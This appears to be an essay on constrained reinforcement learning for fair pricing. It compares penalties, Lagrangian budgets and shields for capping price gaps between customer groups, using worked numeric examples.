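The seller sets prices over T periods for two groups whose demand is unknown. The gap between the groups, in price or another measure such as demand, should stay below a fraction λ of the gap that maximising revenue would produce. In the two-group market, maximising revenue produces a price gap of 4.54, so a cap of 2 corresponds to a λ of about 0.44.

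The standard measure of success in such problems is regret: the expected revenue that the best permitted prices would have brought in over the T periods, minus what the algorithm earned. With the soft constraint, violations count too:

regret = Σ [R* − R(pₜ) + γ·eₜ].

R* is the revenue per period from the best permitted prices, R(pₜ) is the expected revenue from the prices in period t, eₜ is the excess, and γ is the weight of the penalty on the excess. With a cap of 2, R* is about 5.30. Setting the price at 6.40 for both groups for one period earns 4.95 and adds 0.35 to the regret. Setting the prices at 6.54 and 2.00 earns 0.58 more than R* but has an excess of 2.54, so with γ = 1 it adds 1.96 to the regret.

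The algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^(4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per period therefore shrinks as T^(−1/5), and halving it takes 32 times as many periods. For pricing problems without a fairness limit, regret usually grows as √T, so halving the average takes four times as many periods.

A rough count explains the exponent. Revenue is almost flat around its peak, so to locate the unconstrained best price to within ε, the seller has to detect revenue differences of about ε², which takes about 1/ε⁴ trials. Each trial costs something because it uses prices away from the best permitted ones. An error of ε in the limit then costs about ε in every remaining period. The total cost, about 1/ε⁴ + εT, is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/5), which makes it about T^(4/5). In the journal version, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can beat this rate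 under a strict limit on prices, so the slow learning isn't a defect of the soft version.

The regret bound limits violations only if γ is large enough. Suppose each unit of excess can bring in at most w₀ of extra revenue. Then each unit adds at least γ − w₀ to the regret, and if γ is above w₀, the average excess has to shrink towards zero along with the average regret. If γ is below w₀, an agent can break the limit in every period and still have negative regret. Even with a large γ, the bound limits only the total excess, so some customers may still face a forbidden gap.

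### How large the charge has to be

In the two-group market it is possible to work out w₀ exactly. Assume again that stock never runs short, and write Rᵢ(p) = p·Dᵢ(p) for the expected revenue from group i. Its slope is

Rᵢ′(p) = Dᵢ(1 − bᵢp(1 − Dᵢ)).

When the price gap is at its maximum of 2, the best prices satisfy R₁′(p₁) + R₂′(p₁ − 2) = 0. The solution is the prices given earlier, 5.76 and 3.76 to the nearest cent. Revenue is 4.745 + 0.553 = 5.298 per period, or 158.95 per season, compared with the 159.04 that Qiao and colleagues report from dynamic programming.

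At these prices the two slopes are 0.324 and −0.324. Another cent of gap would bring in about a third of a cent, whether the agent raised group 1's price or lowered group 2's. This gain per cent of loosening is the limit's Lagrange multiplier. According to a theorem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a linear penalty has the same solutions as the limit once the penalty's weight is at least the largest multiplier.

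Here, though, 0.324 isn't quite enough. The theorem's logic works if each extra unit of gap is worth less than the one before. In this market the value first rises, to about 0.34 at a gap of 2.3 or so, because group 2's customers start to buy in larger numbers. An agent that pays 0.33 per unit would lose by widening the gap slightly but would gain by jumping to about 2.65. To rule out every such jump, the charge has to exceed the largest average gain per unit of excess. The maximum comes at a gap of about 2.5, where revenue is 5.467:

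w₀ = (5.467 − 5.298) / 0.5 ≈ 0.338.

| Charge per unit of excess | Best prices | Gap | Revenue per period | Charge per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.54 and 2.00 | 4.54 | 5.88 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 6.32 and 2.21 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 6.08 and 2.47 | 3.61 | 5.78 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 5.82 and 2.86 | 2.96 | 5.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.34 or more | 5.76 and 3.76 | 2.00 | 5.30 | 0 |

At a charge of 0.30, the agent breaks the limit in all 30 periods. It earns 0.32 more per period than it would by complying and loses 0.29 of that to the charge, so it ends the season less than 1 ahead. A small mistake in setting the weight can therefore make an agent that would always have complied exceed the limit by at least half a unit in every period.

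A quadratic charge never brings the agent all the way to the limit, because the first cent of excess adds almost nothing to the charge and still earns a third of a cent. The best excess is roughly 0.16/w, which gives 0.17 for a weight of 1 and 0.016 for a weight of 10. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties typically match the original limit only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisier and the policy overcautious. For a price gap, an easy workaround is to start the charge below the limit. With a weight of 1 and a charge that begins at a gap of 1.84, the best gap is 2.00, but the 1.84 is again calculated from the slope of 0.324.

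When a limit applies to an average, the penalty must too, which makes learning harder. Suppose the firm has promised an average gap of 2, and the agent meets it by switching between gaps of 0 and 3.45. A penalty on each period's excess would punish the wide periods even though the firm is keeping its promise. To penalize the average instead, the agent must estimate it from samples while also estimating how it responds to the policy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that this combination biases the learning signal, and that earlier methods either used extra samples to address the problem or considered only limits without randomness.

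### Choosing a charge without knowing demand

The threshold of 0.338 depends on demand curves that the seller doesn't know and that will change. In the storm described earlier, when group 1's parameter a rises from 5 to 7, the threshold falls to about 0.20, because a seller who must keep the gap at 2 does best by setting prices of about 9.1 and 7.1 and losing nearly all of group 2. If group 2's a rises from 2 to 3 instead, the threshold is 0.43. If twice as many customers arrive during a few holiday periods, every gap earns twice as much and the threshold doubles to 0.68. An agent with a charge of 0.50 would then keep to the limit in ordinary periods but set a gap of 3.3 in the holiday periods.

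For a price gap, however, one charge works whatever the demand curves look like, as long as people buy less at higher prices and stock is plentiful. The agent gives up the whole excess for each customer in the group that pays more. With one such customer per period, that is a linear charge with w = 1. If the agent instead lowers a forbidden price by the excess, it reduces its revenue by at most the excess on each sale it would have made anyway, and it loses no sales. The permitted price therefore always does at least as well as the forbidden price does after the charge. This argument would fail for the third of Maestre and colleagues' groups, whose members buy more readily as prices rise.

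Qiao and colleagues use a weight of 1 for their penalty agent, but they combine the penalty with a fallback price. When the agent proposes a forbidden gap, the system charges both groups 5.50, and the agent's reward is the revenue from that price minus the excess it proposed. The fallback price earns about 4.81 per period, well below 5.30, so proposing a forbidden gap would be a bad choice even without the penalty. In theory, the agent's best policy is therefore the correct one.

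Harms that unfold over time need a different calculation. Suppose a shop that mistreats its customers long enough loses its licence for good. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the most an agent could gain on the way to such a state with the least it would earn by staying safe. If revenue per period lies between r_min and r_max, the harm arrives within H periods, and the agent discounts each later period by a factor δ, then a charge of C in every period after the harm is large enough if

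C > (r_max − r_min)/δ^H − r_max.

To set the penalty C, the designer needs to know only the range of possible revenue, which in the two-group market runs from 0 to 20. With δ = 0.99 and harm that arrives within 30 periods, a C just above 7 is enough. If the harm can take 300 periods to arrive, C has to be almost 390. This suggests that a designer is most likely to set the penalty too low for harm that builds up slowly, such as loss of trust.

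In *ROSARL*, the agent calculates its own penalty for entering an unsafe state, using the difference between the highest and lowest values that the critic has given to any state so far in training. In simulated robot navigation, agents trained this way learned to reach their goals while avoiding hazards that agents trained with constrained methods often hit. The method is meant for failures that end the task, so it fits a revoked licence better than a gap of 2.01. In the two-group market, its penalty would be roughly a whole season's revenue. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also show that a penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, while one that is too large slows its learning. Another option is to adjust the penalty during training until violations fall to a chosen level, which in effect turns the penalty into a budget.

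### Fines as prices

An agent that maximises profit treats a legal fine like any other cost. If the fine grew in proportion to the excess, the agent would choose its prices from the table above. With a fixed fine per violation, a larger gap doesn't increase the fine, so an agent that breaks the limit would choose the gap that maximises its profit, 4.54, and earn 0.58 more per period than by complying, before any fine. The fine deters the agent only if its expected cost exceeds 0.58 per period. If the regulator catches one violation in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 58.

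If a cap on the gap carried the New York City bill's maximum fine of $1,000, and the simulated prices were in dollars, breaking the law would be profitable whenever the chance of a fine was below about one in 1,700 per period. A charge in the reward doesn't depend on violations being caught, because the training program computes every gap. The firm can also set the charge far above the legal fine. If it charges only the expected fine, the agent will break the law whenever that is profitable.

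When a limit protects customers' goodwill, the firm may want the agent to exceed it and accept the loss. If each unit of gap above 2 costs the firm 0.20 in later business, the best gap is 3.61, and an agent is right to post it.

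## The case for a budget on expected violations

A firm that uses a penalty has to guess a weight, train the agent and see what price gap comes out. With a budget, the firm names the outcome it wants, such as an average gap of at most 2, and training looks for the weight that produces it. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), an MDP with a cost in each period as well as a reward. If rₜ is the revenue in period t and cₜ the cost, the agent looks for the policy that solves

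maximise E[r₁ + … + r₃₀] subject to E[c₁ + … + c₃₀] ≤ d.

As before, the constraint limits an expected total, and d is the budget. The expectation averages over which customers arrive and any randomness in the agent's choice of prices. To hold the average gap to 2 in the two-group market, the firm sets cₜ to the gap in period t and d to 60.

### How training finds the weight

A learning algorithm maximises a single number, so the revenue and the budget have to go into one expression. That expression is the Lagrangian:

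L(π, λ) = E[Σ rₜ] − λ·(E[Σ cₜ] − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a price on the cost and can't be negative. For any fixed λ, maximising L amounts to training with a fixed penalty, on the reward rₜ − λcₜ. Primal-dual training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy for the current λ.
2. Run the policy for a number of seasons and measure its average total cost, Ĉ.
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a small step size.

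The multiplier λ rises while the agent's violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it. Suppose that in the two-group market the gap is measured per period, η is 0.05, and the agent finds the exact best prices in every round. When λ is 0, the gap is 4.54, which is 2.54 over the budget, so λ rises to 0.127. The gap then falls to 3.98, and λ rises to 0.226. In the next round the gap is 3.46, and λ rises to 0.299.

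Training the policy network to completion before every multiplier update would take too much computation, so most implementations update the two side by side and move the multiplier more slowly. According to Rawat, the dominant version pairs this scheme with PPO, a popular learning algorithm. Multipliers tend to swing above and below the right value, and a common remedy is to use a controller from engineering that also reacts to how fast the violation is changing.

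*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an alternative that checks the budget at every update. The algorithm uses data gathered under the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect revenue and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated revenue that keeps the estimated cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. The policies must stay close because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the estimates match the true revenue and cost only to first order around the current policy. The method comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot the budget, but the bound is loose. It grows with γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the agent's discount factor per period, and this equals 9,900 when γ = 0.99.

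### What "zero duality gap" guarantees

For any λ, the maximum of L is an upper bound on the revenue an agent can earn within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget scores its full revenue in L plus a bonus for whatever budget it leaves unused. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the highest revenue possible within the budget. If the gap is zero, that revenue can be found by searching over λ, which has one number per budget. This search is easy because the bound is a convex function of λ.

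*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under every budget (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third that visits each combination of state and action exactly as often as a weighted average of the two. If the best revenue is 100 under one budget and 200 under a looser one, it must be at least 150 under a budget halfway between them. The curve of best revenue against budget is therefore concave, so at any point a straight line with some slope λ can touch it without crossing it.

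The theorem therefore covers agents that are free to randomise in any way. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small for a neural network that can closely approximate every such policy. They concede that most policy networks can't, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of one distribution. The same limit applies to soft actor-critic as described earlier, which has one centre and one spread for each group.

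The guarantee can also fail for a seller who is unsure about demand and wants to stay within budget under the worst plausible transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the duality gap is positive unless the range of plausible probabilities shrinks to a single value.

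### Why a stated budget is easier to defend

Suppose a regulator asks a firm why its agent charges one group more. An outsider can check and dispute a stated limit, such as "the average gap may not exceed 2", but the firm cannot answer by citing a penalty weight of 0.30, which has no meaning outside the training program. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit visibly changes the problem.

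Their other practical argument is about computing time. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the 70% target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. The classifier was right 84% of the time at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They admit that a finer search between two of their weights might well have found one that worked. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the time of a training run, much less than a second run would.

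The advantage of a budget over penalty weights grows with the number of requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained video game characters at Ubisoft. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With two requirements, two of the 49 combinations produced a character that complied and did its job well, but none of the 343 combinations did so with all three.

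They then replaced the weights with simple budgets. The cost is 1 in every step where the character does the forbidden thing and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of time spent doing it, and the budget is a percentage that anybody can understand. A pricing team could write similar budgets, such as "a gap above 2 in at most 1% of periods" or "at least 90% of customers renew", and have a lawyer review the list.

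Even with budgets, the characters were hard to train. With five requirements at once, a character learned to obey all of them but never reached its goal. Roy and colleagues got it to pursue the goal by making success a further requirement. When they set a requirement that no character could meet, never touching the ground, that requirement's multiplier kept growing until training collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers to sum to at most 1.

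How far this applies to a price gap depends on which penalty the firm would otherwise use. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties on the whole quantity but exempt those that apply only to violations, such as the previous section's charge on the excess gap. A charge of 1 per unit of excess gap works for any demand curves, so a budget would save little tuning. The argument from tuning is stronger for limits such as customer retention, which have no such universal weight.

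### Renewal prices and a carbon budget

Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2019), whose work Qiao and colleagues summarise, applied a constrained MDP to insurance renewals. The insurer sets each customer's renewal price to maximise revenue while keeping the share of customers who renew above a set level. The agent observes the customer's financial segment and previous price, and the company's revenue and retention so far. The researchers clustered similar situations and learned the value of each price in each cluster.

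The two-group market can illustrate how such an agent would behave if its demand curves are read as the chance that a customer renews. Without a floor, the best prices of 6.54 and 2.00 keep 62% of customers. With a floor of 70%, the multiplier settles at about 1.17, so the agent values each renewal at the price paid plus 1.17. The best prices fall to 6.26 and 1.49, and revenue drops from 5.88 to 5.79 per period. Everybody pays less, but the gap between the two prices widens from 4.54 to 4.77, because the cheapest way to keep more customers is to cut prices for those most likely to leave. An insurer that wants to protect loyal customers needs a separate limit.

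Rawat's survey reports a fuller test on a simulated factory with a carbon budget. In each period the factory makes up to three units, sells them at 10 each and chooses between dirty and clean energy. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. The budget is 31.35 tons, discounted over time, which is 30% of what the most profitable policy would emit. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, and Rawat compared the exact solution with ten training runs of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state.

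| Method | Return | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution within the budget | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a budget | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Q-learning with a learned multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

Clean energy costs 3 more per unit than dirty energy and saves 2.5 tons of carbon, so the two cost the same when the carbon charge is 3/2.5 = 1.20 per ton. At that charge the agent has no reason to prefer either, and it can use exactly its full carbon budget by randomising between them. At 1.40 per ton, clean energy costs 5.70 per unit with carbon included and dirty energy costs 6.20, so the agent has no reason to use dirty energy. Rawat reports that the exact solution randomises in one state, and that the learning agent found a policy without randomness that comes close.

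The agent earned 4% less than the exact solution, partly because each simulated run was cut off after 100 periods. This is a good result for a method that started with a multiplier of zero and no knowledge of demand. Average emissions were within budget, but their standard error over ten runs was 3.60 tons, which implies a standard deviation of around 11 tons between runs. Several of the ten runs may well have exceeded the budget.

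### An average gap of 2 without any gap of 2

The training run in the two-group market had reached a multiplier of 0.299 after three updates. It never settles down.

| Round | Multiplier | Best gap | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.54 | +0.127 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 3.98 | +0.099 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 3.46 | +0.073 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 5 | 0.199 | 3.61 | +0.081 |
| 6 | 0.280 | 0 | −0.100 |
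| 7 | 0.180 | 3.71 | +0.086 |
| 8 | 0.265 | 0 | −0.100 |

No multiplier λ makes a gap of 2 the best choice. The best prices earn 4.950 per period with no gap, 5.298 with a gap of 2 and 5.742 with a gap of 3.43. Removing the gap lowers the penalty by 2λ and revenue by 0.348, so it beats a gap of 2 whenever λ is above 0.174. Widening the gap from 2 to 3.43 raises revenue by 0.444 and the penalty by 1.43λ, so it beats a gap of 2 whenever λ is below 0.31. Every λ meets at least one of these conditions.

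The switch happens at λ = 0.231, where equal prices and the wide gap are equally good. The best policy within the budget is the alternating plan from earlier, which uses equal prices in 42% of periods and the wide gap (rounded there to 3.45) in the other 58%. It earns 5.41 per period, or 162.3 per season, and breaks a per-period limit of 2 whenever it uses the wide gap.

The agent can do this without randomizing, by posting a gap of 3.53 in 17 of the 30 periods and equal prices in the other 13. The gaps then add up to 60, the revenue is again 162.3, and 57% of periods break the per-period limit. Soft actor-critic can represent this schedule because its policy's centre and spread can vary with the period, but a single centre and spread can't represent a random choice between two distant pairs of prices.

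The duality gap is zero here because the lowest upper bound is also 5.41. The theorem guarantees the best revenue under an average limit, and the alternating policy achieves it. Qiao and colleagues still reject the constrained MDP for price gaps because many interpretations of pricing rules concern harm in single transactions, where occasional violations can be unacceptable even if the policy is fair on average.

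Alternation also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. If the firm launches the policy from round 5, every period has a gap of 3.61. If it launches the one from round 6, the gap is always zero and the seller forgoes 0.46 per period. Only the average gap over rounds approaches the budget of 2. Each update changes λ by η times the overshoot, so after T rounds the average gap exceeds 2 by exactly λ/(ηT), which shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded.

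*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is general. In its simplest example, a robot moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them. For all but one setting of the weights, the best policy neglects at least one of those two places. At the remaining setting, all policies score the same, so the weights don't determine which to choose. The paper proposes training one policy that takes the multiplier λ as an input and continuing to update λ after launch. λ then tracks how far past violations have exceeded the budget. After several wide price gaps, it is high enough that the agent switches to equal prices, and later it falls again. This guarantees the average in the long run, but the switching that caused the complaint becomes permanent.

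### Charging only the excess

If the firm wants a gap of at most 2 in every period, it can keep the budget method but change the cost to cₜ = max(0, gap − 2) and set the budget to zero. Narrow gaps then no longer offset wide ones. Because this cost is never negative, its expected total is zero only if, with probability one, the gap never exceeds 2. The best policy is now the steady gap of 2.

Training also goes better. With the same step size, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.127, 0.226, 0.299 and 0.348, while the gap falls from 4.54 to 3.98, 3.46, 2.97 and finally 2.00. The multiplier has then passed the threshold of 0.338 from the previous section, and it stops moving because no excess remains. In effect, the budget automatically searches for a sufficient penalty. If demand doubles over a holiday and the threshold rises to 0.68, an agent that is still learning will start to break the limit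 again. The multiplier will then climb until the agent stops, but customers will pay the forbidden prices in the meantime.

A budget of zero also falls outside the theorem on the duality gap, because no policy can have an expected excess below zero and so none can meet the budget with room to spare. A finite multiplier is still enough in this market, but only for an agent that posts exact prices. An agent that draws its prices from a normal distribution always has some chance of exceeding the limit, however small the spread. Its measured excess therefore never settles at zero, and the multiplier keeps growing, as it did for the game characters that were not allowed to touch the ground. Such an agent must aim below the limit. If each price has a standard deviation of 0.10, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the agent must aim for a gap of 1.67 to exceed the limit of 2 in only 1%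 of periods. This lowers revenue by roughly 3 per season.

A small positive budget is the obvious compromise, but the agent will use it where it gains the most. If the budget allows an average excess of 0.01, the best policy posts a gap of 2.5 in 2% of periods and 2 in the rest, rather than 2.01 in every period. If the budget counts violations and allows them in 1% of periods, the best policy uses the full gap of 4.54 in those periods, because a large violation counts the same as a small one.

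### Limits on more than the average

Several papers from 2026 try to constrain more than an expected total. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object that an ordinary budget lets an agent mix rare disasters with long stretches of excessive caution. Their agent tracks its accumulated cost and is penalized only for the amount by which a run's total exceeds the budget. In a simulated driving task, a version with an ordinary budget met it on average but often went over, sometimes by more than double. The version penalized only for the excess rarely went far over and gave up relatively little reward. The budget is also an input to the policy, so a firm could tighten it without retraining the agent.

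In the two-group market, a seller who tosses the weighted coin every period has gaps that sum to 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, and exceeds 60 in about half of all seasons. An agent penalized for any excess over 60 would track the total and stop before exceeding it. But the fixed schedule with 17 wide periods would incur no penalty, because it never exceeds 60 and a limit on the season's total, however strict, doesn't limit the gap on a given day.

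*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a bound after every history that can occur. If the allowance is 2 for each remaining period, an agent can no longer post equal prices for 13 periods and save its wide gaps for the last 17, because its expected total gap at that point would be 60, and only 34 is allowed. The coin toss still passes because the expected gap before each toss is 2. The stronger requirement also makes the problem harder. Gan and Mandal prove that the best policy may have to depend on how the agent reached a state. They give an efficient algorithm for such policies, but it needs the transition probabilities, which a pricing agent doesn't have.

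Another approach estimates, for each state, whether the agent can stay within its limits from then on. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, train a network to estimate a risk score. In the simplest case, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of periods until the first violation, or zero if there is never a violation. In the earlier example of a cap that takes effect in period 20, a gap of 4.54 in period 18 makes a violation two periods later unavoidable, so with γ = 0.95 the score is already 0.90. When a change to the policy would raise both revenue and risk, the method removes the part of the change that increases risk. In a simulated braking problem, it stayed safe from every starting state tested and came within about 1% of the best possible result. The exact link between a score of zero and permanent safety assumes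 there is no randomness, but customer behavior is random.

Gan and Mandal also review work on limits that must hold at every step with probability one, and note that such a limit often amounts to a set of safe actions for each state and time. For a cap on the price gap, the safe set is all pairs of prices at most 2 apart. This set is the same in every state and is known before training starts.

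## The case for overriding the agent's price

If a firm knows in advance which prices are forbidden, it can let the agent learn from revenue alone and have a shield correct any forbidden price before customers see it. The posted price will then comply even if the agent is half trained, still exploring, or bought from a supplier who won't explain how it works.

Shielding comes from formal methods, a field of computer science that uses logic to prove what a system can and can't do. Researchers there first attached shields to systems that didn't learn. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They required a shield to enforce a written rule and to interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could make a violation unavoidable.

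### Floors, ceilings and rate limits

The simplest shields for prices are guardrails. A floor f keeps the agent from selling too cheaply, a ceiling c keeps it from charging too much, and a rate limit r prevents sudden jumps. If yesterday's price was p, today's price must lie between

max(f, (1 − r)p) and min(c, (1 + r)p).

The shield moves any price outside this range to the nearer end. In the storm described earlier, it would post the legal ceiling of 7.19. This is also the most profitable legal price, because revenue from group 1 keeps rising until the price reaches 9.16.

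The shield has to check the price after rounding. If the price before the storm was 6.55, the ceiling is 7.205. A till that rounds that to the nearest cent would charge 7.21, which is illegal.

The range of allowed prices can also be empty if the rate limit keeps the price above the ceiling. The shield cannot correct this once it happens, so it has to act earlier.

### Looking ahead

Suppose a price may change by at most 10% a day, and a cap of 100 takes effect tomorrow. If today's price is 120, the rate limit requires tomorrow's price to be at least 108, which is above the cap, so any price the seller sets tomorrow will break at least one rule. A shield that tests each price only against today's rules would still allow 120, because it is legal today.

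The solution is to work backwards from the cap. A price can fall to 100 in one day only if it starts at or below 100/0.9, in two days only if it starts at or below 100/0.9², and so on.

| Days until the cap | Highest safe price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 |
| 1 | 111.11 |
| 2 | 123.45 |
| 3 | 137.17 |
| 4 | 152.41 |
| 5 | 169.35 |

A price of 120 is therefore safe two days before the cap takes effect but not one day before. If yesterday's price was 120, the shield has to keep today's price between 108 and 111.11 so that the seller can charge 100 tomorrow. An agent trained with a penalty would have to learn this through repeated violations, while the shield has a table of safe prices before the first sale.

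Alshiekh and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the price never exceeds 100 after Tuesday". The designer also supplies a rough model of what can happen after each action. The model needs no probabilities, only a list of possible next states that leaves none out. A program then treats the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent who controls everything else:

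1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can force it into a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states appear.

The unmarked states make up the winning region W, from which the agent can always continue to comply. The permitted actions in a state s are

A(s) = {a : every state that can follow s and a lies in W}.

One published example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second may flow out, and any change of the valve has to last at least three seconds. The computed shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at full flow add 6 litres, so opening the valve above that level could cause an overflow that nobody could stop. A petrol station that must hold each price for 24 hours faces the same kind of problem if its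 costs can change during that time.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. To enforce a rate limit in the two-group market, the shield needs no information about demand or stock. It can track only the previous pair of prices and the period, which cuts the number of states from 12.7 million to about 248,000.

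Treating the world as an opponent gives a strong guarantee but can cost the seller revenue. Suppose the seller knows the regulator must give one day's notice before imposing a cap of 100, but not when the cap will come. To be certain of complying, the seller can never charge more than 111.11, even if the cap never arrives. With three days' notice the highest safe price rises to 137.17, and with no notice it falls to 100.

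If a cap arrives without warning, a shield may have no price it can allow. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool that handles such cases by allowing the actions with the lowest probability of a violation. This helps only when some actions are safer than others. With a price of 120 and a cap of 100 tomorrow, a violation is certain whatever the seller does, so every price carries the same risk and the shield would allow them all. A firm therefore has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority and build that into the shield. If the cap is law and the rate limit is only company policy, the cap should take priority.

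### What the guarantee covers

A short induction proves that a shield works. An agent that starts in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads only to states in that region. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among permitted actions, so it holds on the first day of training as well as after launch.

A shield's guarantees depend on the rule and the model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, that these guarantees are "always relative to the world model". The game of Alshiekh and colleagues includes this condition. The shield wins if something happens that the model ruled out, and nothing that happens afterward counts against the proof.

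The shield's model of a price gap is almost trivial, because the firm sets both prices. Failures are more likely in the shield's inputs or in what happens to its output. If the shield approves prices of 5.27 for group 1 and 3.27 for group 2, and the checkout then applies a 1.00 coupon for group 2, the real gap is 3, not 2. If another program puts customers in the wrong groups, the shield compares the wrong prices. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example in which a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked as a collision, but can't make the vision system recognise an obstacle.

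Some promises are impossible for any shield to guarantee. A shop that promises never to charge more than its rival can comply when it posts a price, but the rival may cut its own price a minute later. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that designers often weaken such rules so that violations caused by others don't count. The shop could instead promise to check its rival's price every hour.

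The model matters much more when a rule concerns the consequences of a price. Yan, Yorulmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling*, study a cloud company that rents out graphics processors and sets both a price and a number of machines. If the price is too low for the number of machines, jobs pile up. Delays drive some customers away, which relieves the pressure, but others don't mind waiting and keep submitting work. For the queue to shrink, the machines must be able to handle the work from these patient customers:

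Σ ρₖ · max(0, wₖ/P − 1) < Sμ.

The sum runs over the types of patient customer. P is the price, ρₖ is the share of customers of type k, wₖ measures how much they value the service, S is the number of active machines and μ is the work each one can do. If the left side is larger than the right, the queue grows forever, whatever its starting length.

With one patient type, ρ = 0.3, w = 10 and a capacity Sμ of 1 (illustrative numbers), the guardrail is a price floor of about 2.31. At half the capacity, the floor rises to 3.75. But if w is actually 12, the true floor at full capacity is 2.77, so the shield would allow a price of 2.50 and the queue would grow without limit. Yan and colleagues also assume that demand follows the formula exactly, and acknowledge that random arrivals would require a probabilistic or more cautious guarantee.

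Probabilistic shields exist, but their thresholds are easy to misread. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer calculates the risk of each action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

where v(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent could achieve from s′. It blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, and nothing forces it to be.

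In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four choices, and its total risk may not exceed 10%. A tempting action carries a 10% risk each time. The shield allows it every time because the agent could still choose safe actions from then on. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield can instead track the risk already taken, but such shields tend to be harder to compute and more conservative.

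### Masks, projections and fallback prices

Once a shield can distinguish permitted prices from forbidden ones, it needs a way to prevent the forbidden ones. Krasowski and colleagues sort existing methods into action masking, action projection and action replacement. Masking removes forbidden options before the agent chooses, while projection and replacement correct its choice afterwards.

An action mask removes forbidden prices from the agent's list of options. A policy network that chooses from a list gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. As Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, the mask sets the score of each forbidden option to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. If three options have equal scores and the mask removes one,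 the other two each get a probability of one half. Training uses these adjusted probabilities, so the agent never tries a forbidden price.

With prices in steps of 0.10, the two-group agent has 8,281 price pairs to choose from. A maximum gap of 2 leaves 3,311 of them, and a maximum gap of 1 leaves 1,801. Listing every combination becomes impractical as groups are added, since five groups would have more than six billion. Soft actor-critic draws prices from a continuous range, so there is no list to mask. To keep within a maximum price gap, the agent can instead choose group 1's price first and then a number between −1 and 1, which the program converts into a price for group 2 within the permitted distance.

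Masks can also encode a manager's judgement. Stappert and colleagues restrict an agent to actions within a set distance of what a rule of thumb suggests. In their tests, this led to much better policies for scheduling a car paint shop, and an agent that had to manage peak electricity loads never learned to do so without a mask. They also warn that a mask can be too strict. Suppose a manager usually charges everybody 6.40 and allows the agent to deviate by at most 1.00. The agent can then never offer group 2 a price below 5.40, so it will never find out that half of group 2 would buy at 2.00.

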